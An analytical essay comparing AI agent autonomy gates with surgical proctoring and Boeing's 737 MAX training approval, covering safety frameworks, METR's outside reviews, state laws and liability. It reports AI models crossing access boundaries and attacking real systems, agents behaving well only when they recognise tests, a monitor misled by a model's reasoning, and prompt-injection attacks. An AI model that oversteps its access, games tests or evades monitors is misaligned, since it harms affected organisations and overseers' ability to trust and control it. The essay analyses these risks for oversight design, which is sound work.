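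These rates are probably much higher than in normal use, because an automated tester was trying to provoke bad behavior. In every harmful run, the model also correctly believed that at least part of its surroundings was fake. Anthropic considers such behavior unlikely when nobody has asked for a cyberattack. Anthropic's results on ordinary programming tasks are a little less reassuring. When a task was impossible without crossing a boundary, Mythos 5 tried to cross it in 59% of runs and Opus 5 in 15%, while Mythos 5.1 never did.

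Reviewing more routine work wouldn't reveal this problem, since the agent rarely has reason to doubt that routine work is real. Tests that deliberately give mixed signals about whether the work is real might, and Anthropic has added some. But the safeguard here should be limits on the agent's access, not its record. Anthropic believes the incidents would not have happened if the tests had been properly cut off from the internet. Similarly, an agent without access to a company's live database can't wreck it by mistaking it for a practice copy.

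### What stands in for a license

A surgeon who is new to the robot already has a medical license and years of practice, which is why a hospital can reasonably accept so few supervised cases. An agent's nearest equivalents are the vendor's tests before release and the previous version's record. Both are weaker, for the reasons above, so the agent needs more supervised tasks to make up for the years of practice it lacks.

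A surgeon can be held personally liable for harming a patient, and an AI agent can't make up for the lack of that liability by completing more cases. Bildsten settled with Taylor's family, and a surgeon who keeps harming patients can lose her hospital privileges and her license. An agent has no money or career to lose, so someone else has to be responsible for the harm it causes.

*The Clinician's Veto* (LaRocco, Tan and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 136 American clinicians who prescribe drugs about hypothetical cases in which an AI's prescription had harmed a patient. They assigned more responsibility to organizations, such as the AI company and the health system, than to the doctor. They accepted more responsibility themselves if the system had flagged its choice as uncertain and a clinician had agreed with it. Holding doctors less responsible serves clinicians' interests, but it is also fair,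 since a doctor who never saw a prescription couldn't have stopped it.

Most respondents would not allow an AI to prescribe alone unless it passed uncertain cases to a clinician. A good surgeon does something similar when she switches to open surgery or calls a colleague. An agent can do this only if its confidence is lower when it is about to fail. Rabanser and colleagues found that recent models were better at estimating how often they succeed overall. But on GAIA's open-ended tasks, they had become no better at distinguishing their wrong answers from their right ones, and some of the newest were worse. A company should therefore test both whether an agent hands over the right cases and how well it handles the rest.

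Insurance could partly replace personal liability, however much responsibility the law gives developers. An insurer that has to pay for an agent's failures has reason to demand a strict gate. Trout and colleagues propose setting premiums partly by how well an agent performs in tests. Many of them work for insurers or for a company that specializes in insuring AI, so they would benefit from a larger market. They report that insurers currently limit coverage to tens of millions of dollars and exclude some large failures that begin with the model's provider. Because insurers specialize in pricing risk, these limits are a reason for caution about letting agents act alone.

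### People who try to trick it

An attacker can try 10,000 different stories on an AI agent to find one that makes it do something dangerous. Nobody does this to a surgeon, though patients sometimes lie and a sales representative may press for one more robotic case.

People can do that to an agent. In a prompt injection, for example, an attacker hides instructions in an e-mail or web page that the agent will read, hoping it will follow them. If one such message in 10,000 works, the agent could handle years of honest requests without encountering a message that works. But an attacker who tries 10,000 different messages has a 63% chance of finding at least one, and can then use it against every copy of the agent.

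Trout and colleagues describe a weakness that affected all agents on Salesforce's Agentforce platform and could have exposed customers' data, as well as attacks that could spread from one agent to another. Researchers have so far only demonstrated such attacks, which have caused no major loss, and developers tend to fix known weaknesses quickly. But attackers will have more reason to try as agents handle more money.

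A clean record predicts later performance only if later cases resemble earlier ones, and an attacker deliberately picks cases that don't. A record of handling honest requests should therefore be given no weight in judging whether an agent can resist attacks. Rabanser and colleagues leave deliberate attacks out of their measures of reliability. A company can learn more by paying skilled people to attack the agent, as outside testers did with Doctronic's system. It should still limit what the agent can spend, send or delete, because the testers may miss a trick that a criminal finds later.

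### Where an agent is easier to test

Other differences favor the agent. A surgeon may need years to do 1,000 operations, each on a patient she could harm. A company can test an agent on thousands of invented cases without endangering anyone, including the rare and difficult kinds that a proctor would keep away from a beginner. These tests are weaker evidence if the agent can tell the cases are invented, but they can still show that it lacks a skill.

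Computers can also record everything an agent does, so a developer can check its past work in a way no hospital could check its surgeons' past operations. After the first incidents involving its models came to light, Anthropic searched about 481 million records of their activity for others. A first scan picked out 9.2 million records, which Claude then reviewed. The search found the four known incidents and nothing else as serious.

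Reviewers can miss incidents even when an agent's actions are fully recorded. Anthropic's original search covered about 141,000 records, but not the ones that contained the fourth incident. One of its monitoring programs would also have flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions in the worst incident, because the model's written reasoning led the program to treat the setting as simulated. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and gave the program only the instructions, the actions and their results, it flagged about 50%. Reviewers should probably look at what an agent did before they read its explanation.

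Perhaps the greatest advantage is that a company can repeat an AI agent's decision and change one thing. Nobody can rerun Taylor's operation to see whether Bildsten would have stopped sooner with a proctor in the room. Anthropic did something like this with the model that had attacked a company it knew to be real. In replays of the original situation, the model accessed the company's systems 69% of the time. Further evidence that the company was real made almost no difference. A notice that access was not permitted cut the figure to 23%, and a direct prohibition from the operator cut it to zero.

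Finally, a company can withdraw permission from every copy of an agent within minutes if it controls the computers they run on. Someone has to notice the problem first, though. A hospital that suspends one surgeon can send her patients to a colleague, but a company that suspends every copy of its agent needs people who can take over the work.

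## How do sellers weaken tests that stand between them and sales?

Sellers weaken a test mainly by influencing its design and what the testers know, often without breaking any rule. The surgical evidence suggests five routes:

- proposing the threshold, as Intuitive seems to have done at Harrison by supplying information that suggested two proctored operations were enough;
- supplying the assessors, as robot manufacturers did in Britain and Ireland by choosing and paying the proctors;
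- choosing an easy measure, as Intuitive's spokeswoman did by pointing to the results of all da Vinci patients, most of whom had experienced surgeons;
- paying staff by use, as Intuitive did by tying sales teams' pay to a quota of operations;
- changing the program after approval, as Intuitive did by cutting the exam and training days it had described to the FDA.

A seller that takes one of these routes hasn't necessarily weakened a test. A quota, for example, gives staff a reason to want less supervision, but someone still has to lower the requirement. Most of the surgical evidence also comes from one lawsuit. Boeing's effort to spare 737 MAX pilots from simulator training is a better case for checking the pattern, because congressional investigators obtained about 600,000 pages of records from Boeing, its regulator, airlines and others.

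### What Boeing stood to lose

The 737 MAX is an updated version of the 737 Next Generation, which thousands of pilots already flew. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had to decide how much extra training those pilots needed. Boeing wanted "Level B" training, which pilots can do on a computer, without a simulator. The FAA agreed in 2016 and estimated that the course it approved would take pilots about two hours.

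Two of the new planes crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing all 346 people on board. In both crashes, software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the plane's nose down because of false data from a sensor, and the pilots couldn't recover.

Boeing had a large financial stake in Level B. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, describes a contract that Boeing signed with Southwest Airlines in December 2011. Boeing promised to pay Southwest $1 million per plane if Southwest's pilots could not fly the old and new models interchangeably. Boeing would also cover training costs beyond ten hours. The staff put Boeing's exposure at nearly $400 million. That figure seems to include 115 planes that Southwest only had an option to buy. Without them, the total would be about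 $280 million.

The contract is strong evidence of commercial pressure, but it doesn't show who felt it. The two executives who ran the MAX program told investigators they were largely unaware of the contract. But one of them, chief project engineer Michael Teal, said avoiding simulator training "was a design objective" of the program, so they hardly needed to know about the contract to pursue that goal.

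### How Boeing got Level B

In a July 2014 press release, two years before the FAA reached that decision, Boeing stated that pilots of the older model "will not require a simulator course to transition to the 737 MAX."

The FAA's evaluators disagreed at first. In a May 2015 memo, they listed six systems on the new plane that might call for more training, and thought pilots would need a full flight simulator for one of them. They also noted that it was "common practice for the manufacturer to request minimal pilot training" because of the cost to airlines.

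Mark Forkner, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737, dealt with the evaluators. In February 2015 he asked the program's leaders to intervene with them. That November he wrote that it would be a "planet-killer for the MAX" to lose Level B over one of the six systems, the one that warned pilots about excessive banking. The evaluators provisionally granted Level B in August 2016. A month later Boeing gave Forkner's team an award for helping develop the training.

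This change of mind doesn't by itself show that Boeing weakened the test. The evaluators had run flight tests by then, and the FAA believed Boeing had resolved its concerns about the six systems. Regulators should be able to change their minds when they get better evidence.

MCAS wasn't among the six systems, and Boeing had a reason to keep it that way. In a 2013 e-mail summarizing a meeting about MCAS, a Boeing employee warned that "if we emphasize MCAS is a new function", there might be more certification and training to do. In March 2016 Boeing redesigned MCAS to operate at lower speeds and gave it more power over the plane. A few hours after managers approved the change, Forkner asked the FAA to let Boeing leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual, saying it operated only "WAY outside of the normal operating envelope." The FAA agreed.

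According to the House committee, the evaluators didn't learn of the redesign until after the first crash, so they had based their training decision on a version of MCAS that no longer existed. Investigators could not establish whether anyone had told Forkner about the redesign by the time he wrote to the FAA.

Boeing also had test results that, as far as the investigators could tell, the FAA never saw. In a 2012 simulator session, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly, and found the result "catastrophic." Boeing assumed that pilots would respond within about four seconds. The company repeated the ten-second finding in six internal documents between 2015 and 2018.

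At least four of the Boeing employees who prepared, reviewed or received those documents were authorized representatives, who work for the manufacturer but are supposed to act for the FAA. The investigators found no sign that any of them passed the finding on. In a 2016 company survey of such representatives, 39% believed they had experienced "undue influence." This is weak evidence about what happened with MCAS, but it suggests a risk in letting a seller employ the people who check its work. Utah relied on a similar arrangement when Doctronic's own physicians reviewed the company's renewals.

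After the FAA had approved Level B, Boeing tried to dissuade airlines from doing more than the minimum. In March 2017, Forkner wrote to a colleague about the possibility of required simulator training, "Boeing will not allow that to happen." In June he complained that Lion Air, the Indonesian airline that later had the first MAX crash, might want a simulator, "maybe because of their own stupidity." Over the next two days he persuaded an airline, presumably Lion Air, to drop the idea.

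Boeing's executives gave a safety reason for avoiding simulator training. A pilot might fly the old model in the morning and the new one in the afternoon, they said, so it is safer if the two handle alike. This is a good argument for building similar planes but a poor one for talking an airline out of training, because a few hours in a simulator would not have made the planes less alike.

It is also unclear whether simulator training would have prevented the crashes. MCAS wasn't on the evaluators' list of systems that worried them, so pilots might have spent the session practicing something else. The omissions about MCAS probably did more harm than the choice of Level B, because the evaluators couldn't ask for training on a danger they didn't know about.

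Boeing reversed itself in January 2020 and recommended simulator training for all MAX pilots, leaving the final decision to regulators. It cited changes to the plane and test results, so it wasn't quite admitting that the original training had been inadequate. But according to a New York Times report that the investigators cite, pilots in those tests had not used the right emergency procedures.

### What the courts decided

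In January 2021 Boeing agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion to resolve a charge of conspiring to defraud the FAA's evaluators. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States v. The Boeing Company*, the company admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the evaluators about the speeds at which MCAS could operate. The department wrote that Boeing "fraudulently obtained" a training decision based on "incomplete and inaccurate information." The department later found that Boeing had breached the agreement, and the two sides made a new one.

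Forkner was the only Boeing employee to face criminal charges. A jury acquitted him in March 2022, according to a note now at the top of the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Boeing 737 MAX Chief Technical Pilot Indicted for Fraud*. Koenig reports in *Former Boeing test pilot found not guilty of deceiving FAA* that the jurors took less than two hours to clear him of four counts of wire fraud. They found too little evidence that he meant to deceive anyone, Flying reported, and one juror blamed a "corporate and regulatory failure of communication."

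The acquittal is consistent with Boeing's admission. A company may settle to avoid a trial, and its admission doesn't bind an employee who denies the charge. Prosecutors also had to prove that Forkner intended to defraud, and a regulator can get wrong information without anyone intending it. If engineers change a system without telling the person who describes it to the regulator, the test is weaker even if that person is honest.

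The case fits most of the five routes. Boeing proposed the threshold and advertised it early. It employed some of the people who checked its work, and it rewarded staff for getting Level B, though with an award rather than a quota. It also changed MCAS after the evaluators had formed a view of it. But the FAA's own staff made the training decision, and they had been willing to disagree with Boeing. Boeing weakened the test most by controlling what they knew. None of the five routes quite covers this, although it resembles Harrison's reliance on Intuitive for information about the da Vinci.

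### AI developers set their own thresholds

The companies that build the most capable AI models largely write their own safety thresholds, and they usually also run the tests and decide whether a model has passed. Most of these thresholds concern extreme dangers, such as a model that could help someone make a biological weapon, rather than how often an agent makes mistakes in ordinary work. They still count as gates here because a developer that takes them seriously may have to delay a release.

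Anthropic significantly weakened its main commitment in February 2026. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), the company had publicly committed not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk "below acceptable levels." In version 3.0, it separated the safeguards it plans to adopt in any case from those it thinks the whole industry needs, and it no longer promises to adopt the second group on its own.

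Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the rewrite. First, it had struggled to tell whether a model had crossed a threshold. In biology, for example, its models passed most of the quick tests, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but those results didn't show that the risk was high. Second, governments had acted more slowly than it had hoped. Third, one company might not be able to achieve some of the safeguards that future models would need. Anthropic cited RAND, a research organization, which had reported that protecting models against the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible."

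Anthropic also argues that if one careful developer stopped while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. This safety argument is also convenient for a company that would lose customers by stopping. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) concedes that safety work can conflict with "immediate competitive and commercial priorities."

Anthropic still commits to delaying a very capable model in two situations. One is when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. The other is when every competitor that has one, or soon will, can make a strong case that the danger is contained, and Anthropic can't yet match them. In a close race with a careless rival, neither commitment applies. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" a pause in other cases too, but that leaves the decision open.

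The chief executive and a safety officer normally make that decision. If their reasoning depends heavily on how risky other companies' models are, the board and a separate trust must also approve. Anthropic excludes outside reviewers who have a financial interest in the company but sets no such condition for these two officers, who presumably own shares.

According to the policy's published list of changes, Anthropic narrowed its security standard for more dangerous models in May 2025, the same month it put the standard into use. The standard no longer covered sophisticated insiders who might steal a model. The timing looks bad, but the explanation is reasonable. For the weapons risk in question, Anthropic was mainly worried about large numbers of users getting past a model's safeguards, and a few employees capable of theft would add little to that risk.

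The threshold for AI that automates AI research is harder to judge. It helps determine when a model counts as "highly capable", and therefore when the commitments to delay apply. Anthropic revised the threshold in April 2026 and again in July. Under the July version, a model that speeds up research doesn't cross the threshold if overall AI progress is steady or slowing, even if progress would have been much slower without AI. Anthropic explained that the threshold is meant to capture the start of dramatic self-improvement and has been difficult to define.

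That may well be a better definition of the danger. But it makes the threshold harder to cross in at least one situation, and Anthropic wrote in February that its models had clearly approached some of its thresholds. A hospital would invite the same suspicion if it changed its definition of a proctored case when a surgeon had nearly finished the required cases, even if the new definition made more sense.

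Not every change favored the company. In April 2026 Anthropic gave the trust the power to request outside reviews of its risk reports and to approve the reviewers. The company also publishes each change with an explanation, whereas the FAA's evaluators learned of the MCAS redesign only after a crash. Publication lets outsiders object to a change but gives them no power to block it.

In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, GovAI, a research organization that studies AI governance, welcomes the new reports but notes that they still depend largely on what Anthropic says about itself. GovAI prefers honesty about constraints to promises that a company won't keep, but it worries that other developers will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. This seems right. A company that expects to break a commitment under pressure should say so beforehand, but customers and governments should then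 stop treating the old commitment as protection.

### OpenAI's clause about rivals

OpenAI had already announced in April 2025 that it "may adjust" its requirements if another leading developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It said it needed to respond to changes in the field. It set four conditions: it would confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, check that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards "more protective", presumably than the rival's.

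These conditions are stricter than the first half of the clause suggests, but OpenAI decides whether it has met them. If several developers had clauses like this, one careless rival's release could let all of them relax their standards, and each could still say it was more careful than the worst. It is unclear whether OpenAI has ever used the clause, so the clause is evidence of competitive pressure and of a way to weaken the gate, but not that OpenAI weakened a test for any particular model.

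Another change in the update is easier to classify. Fortune (2025) reported criticism that testing for the ability to spread disinformation and undermine democracy, once mandatory, had become voluntary. Dropping such a requirement weakens the gate for that danger, whatever the motive. The change may still have been sensible if the test measured the wrong thing. Fortune notes that persuasiveness isn't necessarily harmful, and that researchers have used chatbots to get people to question conspiracy theories.

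*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a blog post from the time, argues that the revised framework is not much of a commitment. One complaint is that OpenAI says almost nothing about the tests that determine whether a model has crossed a threshold. This matters more than the rival clause, because a strict threshold does little to constrain a company that can choose an easy test.

Developers still have this choice under new laws. OpenAI (2026) published a separate framework in May to explain how its practices fit California's and the European Union's rules, but it still bases its definitions of serious risks on its own Preparedness Framework.

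### Did companies shorten their tests?

The evidence that OpenAI shortened its testing is thin. An article in The Decoder about the April 2025 update mentioned reports that the company had "significantly shortened" its safety reviews since releasing GPT-4, but this is a secondhand account. A shorter review can also still be a good one. OpenAI was moving toward automated tests, supplemented by in-depth reviews, and a computer can run tests in an afternoon that would take people weeks.

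A short deadline, like a sales quota, is evidence only of pressure. To show that the company weakened the test, someone would need evidence that it skipped checks, or that testers missed problems they would have found with more time.

Anthropic has also reduced how often it tests, for a reason not obviously related to sales. In October 2024 it lengthened the maximum interval between full assessments from three months' worth of improvements to six, because it had found that the shorter interval led teams to test often instead of thoroughly. That is plausible, but a model can change a lot in six months, so the longer interval helps only if the less frequent tests are better.

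### The case for involving the seller

The seller usually knows the product best, and without Intuitive's advice Harrison would have had to guess. The FAA likewise needed more information from Boeing, whose own test pilot discovered how dangerous a slow reaction could be. In 2012, a Boeing engineer asked whether to assume that some pilots would not recognize the problem in time, a concern that proved justified.

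A seller can also hold itself to a standard before anyone else requires it. Anthropic reports that its policy led it to build better filters against requests for help with biological weapons, and that it adopted stronger safeguards when it wasn't sure its models had crossed the threshold. This is the company's own account, but it shows that a voluntary standard can have some effect when the cost is tolerable, and Anthropic described the cost here as reasonable.

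An excessive requirement delays benefits. In January 2020 American Airlines had one MAX simulator for the 4,200 pilots who flew its 737s. If pairs of pilots had trained for three hours each and the simulator had run 20 hours a day, training them all would have taken more than ten months, a serious delay for an airline with new planes waiting. But airlines may have owned so few simulators partly because Boeing had spent years telling them they wouldn't need any.

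A requirement can even make the product less safe. According to the House committee, Boeing avoided some safety features, such as a backup way of calculating airspeed, partly because adding them might have triggered a requirement for simulator training. An AI company might put off a safety update if every change sent its agents back to full review. Regulators could reduce this problem by requiring less retesting for changes that only add protection, but someone other than the seller would have to confirm that a change does only that.

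Accidents are expensive too, so a seller also has a financial reason to want a good test. Boeing agreed in 2021 to pay $2.5 billion, including $1.77 billion to compensate airlines and $500 million for crash victims' families, according to AIN's *Boeing To Pay $2.5 billion in Penalties for 737 Max Misdeeds* (2021). A year earlier, Boeing had estimated the total cost of the crashes at $19 billion, according to a Guardian article that the House investigators cite.

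This argument is weaker than it looks. The payment Boeing would have owed Southwest was at most about 2% of $19 billion. On those two sums alone, avoiding simulators would have paid off if it raised the chance of such a disaster by less than about two percentage points. People are bad at estimating small risks, particularly when the alternative is a certain bill. The executives running the program also said they hadn't known about the ten-second finding, in which case they couldn't have included it in any estimate.

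The prospect of paying for a catastrophe may deter AI companies even less than it deterred Boeing, because the catastrophes Anthropic and OpenAI are trying to prevent could cost far more than either company could pay.

Buyers can also want a weaker test. An airline that has bought a plane wants pilots flying it, and a hospital that has bought a robot wants surgeons using it. Boeing promised Southwest the $1 million per plane because the airline valued easy training. Many users of coding agents turn off permission checks without a salesperson encouraging them.

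Buyers don't all want the same thing, though. At least one of Boeing's customers was considering more training than the FAA required, until Forkner talked it out of the idea. Advice from someone who didn't work for Boeing would have served a buyer like that better.

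## What keeps such a test independent of the seller?

The remedy with the best evidence is to have someone other than the seller choose and pay the assessor, and to have somebody recheck part of the assessor's work. In a randomized experiment in India, a package of changes like these cut false reports by about 80%. There is much less evidence for outside review of AI developers, new state laws, lawsuits, insurance or disclosure, though each could block some of the ways sellers weaken a test.

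### Who chooses and pays the assessor

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required its more polluting factories to submit a yearly audit of their emissions. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor. Working with the state's pollution regulator, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement over two years.

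Under the old system, auditors had to renew their certificates every two years and could audit the same factory for at most three years in a row. The regulator could strike off any who filed inaccurate reports. Even so, some auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements they reported. Factories and auditors told the researchers that a report could cost as little as 10,000 rupees, then about $200. Factories that stayed under the old rules paid about 24,000 rupees on average, and a proper audit would have cost most of them more than that.

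The researchers randomly put about half of the experiment's 473 factories under new rules. They assigned each of these factories an auditor at random and paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a common fund, enough to cover the work and leave a modest profit. Staff from engineering colleges then came back unannounced to retake 20% of the readings, typically about ten days after the auditor's visit. The colleges could not audit these factories, so they weren't competing with the auditors for customers. In the second year, pay also depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

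Under the old rules, 29% of audits falsely reported that a reading was within the legal limit. Under the new rules, about 6% did. Average emissions also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, about a fifth of the typical spread in readings. Most of the drop came from the dirtiest factories, which risked the heaviest penalties and so probably worried most about an honest audit.

Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time, and they reported more truthfully when the factory wasn't their customer. The improvement therefore didn't depend on finding more honest firms. Likewise, the proctors in Britain and Ireland whom manufacturers chose and paid may be conscientious people working under poor terms.

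The researchers introduced the changes as a package, so they can't say how much each one contributed. They argue that the parts depend on each other. If nobody rechecks the readings, a factory can bribe even a well-paid auditor. If factories still choose their auditors, auditors can still win business by being known as lenient, even with rechecks. This is plausible, but it means a hospital that adopted only one of the changes couldn't expect the same result.

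Pollution is also easier to recheck than surgery. Nobody can repeat an operation ten days later, though a second surgeon could score videos of a random sample of operations. An AI agent's work is easier to recheck than surgery, because a computer can save the request, the agent's action and the reviewer's decision for someone else to examine.

The new audits cost about 21,000 rupees more than the old ones, not counting the rechecks, and the researchers raised the money themselves. A permanent scheme would need steady funding, such as a fee on every robot sold or prescription renewed, paid to a body that the seller doesn't control. The sums needn't be large. In Utah, for example, outside physicians would do 50 reviews to recheck 20% of the first 250 prescriptions in a drug group.

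Under the new rules, auditors still arranged their visits in advance, so a factory could run its cleaning equipment just for that day. An AI agent that recognizes a test could similarly behave well only while being tested, and even an honest assessor may not notice. The Gujarat scheme's surprise rechecks address this problem.

### What METR could see and what it could publish

The nonprofit METR has done the most detailed outside reviews of an AI developer so far. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, October 2026) assessed Anthropic's claim that, as of July, misalignment in its models posed a low risk of catastrophe. Misalignment means that a model pursues aims its developer didn't intend.

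Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

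The reason METR and Anthropic agree matters as much as the fact that they do. If a hospital lets a surgeon work alone because she does only minor operations, it has to reconsider when she wants to do major ones. As the models become more capable, METR will likewise have to reconsider whether it still agrees with Anthropic.

The reviewers worked only from the internal version of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) and described their review as "relatively lightweight." Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, but did neither. The reviewers say the company's feedback led only to minor changes and didn't alter their conclusions. But if a company can veto reviews, outsiders will mostly see the ones it can tolerate. The *Risk Report* also includes Claude's review of the misalignment assessment, which may catch mistakes but isn't independent, because Claude is Anthropic's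 own model.

METR then did two much more detailed reviews, which it published on November 5. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that over eleven weeks, Anthropic gave METR benchmark scores for unreleased models, internal training measurements and time with its researchers. Anthropic could decline individual requests. METR didn't ask to use the unreleased models and wasn't given access to them.

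In one of these reviews, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators again agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low. But they thought it plausible that the models Anthropic had in mid-July had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for AI that automates AI research. Anthropic had revised its threshold in this area twice since April, which made an outside opinion on whether the models had crossed it particularly useful.

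METR could also compare what Anthropic told the public with what it wrote privately. In the public report, Anthropic said AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2." In the private version, according to Brinsa, Anthropic gave a central estimate of just under two and added that the true figure might plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators. The public statement wasn't false, but most readers would have inferred a lower number.

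The main difficulty was publication. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators could share their highest-level conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR's terms still allowed it to disclose the redactions and whether its findings depended on them.

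A company could redact the same material out of a reasonable safety concern or to hide it from competitors, and outsiders can't tell which motive decided a particular redaction. A government office with staff allowed to read the full text could settle disputes over what to remove, though those staff would need technical knowledge and protection from lobbying.

Anthropic had already loosened some of its terms for METR three weeks before these two reviews came out. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on October 15 that a METR team now had access similar to an employee's, and stated that evaluators should not own shares in the company they evaluate. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reported that the team has six members and that Anthropic cannot veto their conclusions. Anthropic can still require them to redact certain sensitive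 findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026), published in September, argues that it is not. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a building with some of them. Gyges argues that METR would probably have to withdraw if it followed the rules for accountants. Gyges also thinks that METR has too few people for the job, and that Anthropic can take back any authority it grants METR.

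The social ties haven't stopped METR from publishing unwelcome findings. In May, for example, METR (2026) found that an earlier Anthropic report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risk from AI that automates research, and Anthropic prepared changes to it. The objection about authority is harder to answer. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared embedded evaluators to the government supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. But a bank can't remove its supervisors, who work for an agency with power over it.

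METR's access has also varied between reviews. For an earlier review of a report on sabotage by AI models, METR (2026) received an unredacted copy and answers to more than two dozen questions, which was more access than the October reviewers had. An evaluator who has to negotiate access each time has some reason to stay on good terms with the company, even if no money is involved.

Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there is a more basic problem, because there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control, and developers don't make standardized claims about it that an auditor could verify. Cotra therefore thinks it is premature to talk of "auditing" and wants the evidence made public so that other researchers can help develop the methods. If the evidence stays private, outsiders still have to rely on trust,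 though trusting METR's judgment is an improvement on trusting Anthropic's.

This problem is much smaller for the gates discussed here. A company can count how many of an agent's refund replies were wrong, whereas nobody knows how to measure the chance that an AI system escapes control. An outsider with access to the records could recheck the count using existing methods. This would take some staff time and reduce customers' privacy somewhat, and the main weakness would be that the company supplies the records.

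### What three state laws require

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most capable AI models to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days, and it protects whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. It will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois's SB 315, a similar law, also takes effect at the start of 2027. It is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

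None of these laws requires a developer to show that its agent makes few mistakes before a customer lets the agent send money or change a website without review. Utah could impose such a requirement on Doctronic because the company needed the state's permission to prescribe. California's permits for driverless cars work the same way. Nobody needs a license to answer refund requests, so no regulator can hold an agent back until it has a good record.

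The laws could still make it harder to weaken a test quietly. If a framework is public, outsiders can see when a developer lowers its own standard. Whistleblower protection might encourage an employee to speak up about a finding like the ten-second reaction time that Boeing's staff kept repeating in internal documents. Incident reports could gradually build a record of failures across companies, but only if the companies notice them, and Anthropic's first search of its own records missed one of its four break-ins.

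The penalties are light. New York's maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million, at most 0.2% of the annual revenue of any developer that the quoted threshold covers. Bad publicity would probably matter more to a developer with a valuable model ready for release.

The Illinois audits may be the most useful of these requirements, but that depends on who chooses and pays the auditors. Gujarat's old system also had certified outside auditors, who worked on a yearly schedule and could lose their certification, yet more than a quarter of its audits were false. Illinois could assign the auditors itself and recheck a sample of their work. Even then, the audits would show only whether a developer had followed its own framework, which the developer can rewrite to make it easier to follow.

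Sellers also try to influence the laws. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) discusses a leaked federal bill, drafted by Anthropic, that would have overridden significant parts of state AI law. Mowshowitz considered it stronger in some ways than a rival bill, weaker in others, and not clearly better than passing nothing. Amodei replied to a critic that Anthropic had played a key role in passing SB 53 when AI regulation was unpopular, and had argued for a stronger version than the one that passed.

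A company may sincerely want regulation and still prefer the rules it wrote itself. A single national law would also be cheaper to follow than several state ones. Legislators need technical advice from developers, just as Harrison needed advice from Intuitive, but they would be safer getting some of it from people with nothing to sell.

### Lawsuits and insurance

Liability removes the need to choose a number of supervised cases in advance. A company that removes supervision too early has to pay if someone gets hurt, so it has a reason to find the right number itself.

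California is trying to hold an AI developer responsible in this way. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. California sued OpenAI on November 16, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, the Los Angeles Times reported in *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026). The allegations are so far unproven, but a ruling for the state could give every developer a financial reason to isolate its tests properly, even where no regulation specifies how.

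Surgical cases suggest how slow and uncertain this kind of pressure can be. The Washington Supreme Court ordered a new trial more than eight years after Taylor's operation. *Medicolegal aspects of robotic-assisted surgery* covers 61 American malpractice cases from 2006 to 2021. That is a tiny number compared with the operations performed in those years, although the legal database it uses wouldn't include every claim. Defendants won 77.8% of verdicts between 2014 and 2021. Patients who received money got about $1.25 million on average.

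A court may also assign all the blame to parties other than the vendor. In one case in the review, a woman died after a robotic hysterectomy because nobody noticed her bowel was leaking. The court assigned 40% of the blame to the surgeon, 40% to a staffing agency and 20% to the hospital. The vendor may well have done nothing wrong. But if vendors rarely pay damages, lawsuits will give them little reason to recommend more supervision.

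Doctronic has accepted responsibility more directly. *Utah tests AI to renew prescriptions without doctors* (Salivio, 2026) reported that the company had arranged malpractice insurance that explicitly covers its AI. Doctronic says this gives the AI the same legal responsibility as a doctor who prescribes a drug. Its co-founder, Oskowitz, said of problems patients might have, "we will take the risk."

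The insurer should care a great deal about the AI's record. Doctronic initially charged $4 per renewal, so it would need about 313,000 renewals to bring in as much as the average payment in the surgical cases. A prescription error might cost less than a botched operation, and many errors would never lead to a payment. Still, the insurer would want serious errors to be far rarer than 250 reviewed prescriptions can show. Ruling out a serious error rate of one in 313,000 would take roughly 940,000 prescriptions without such an error.

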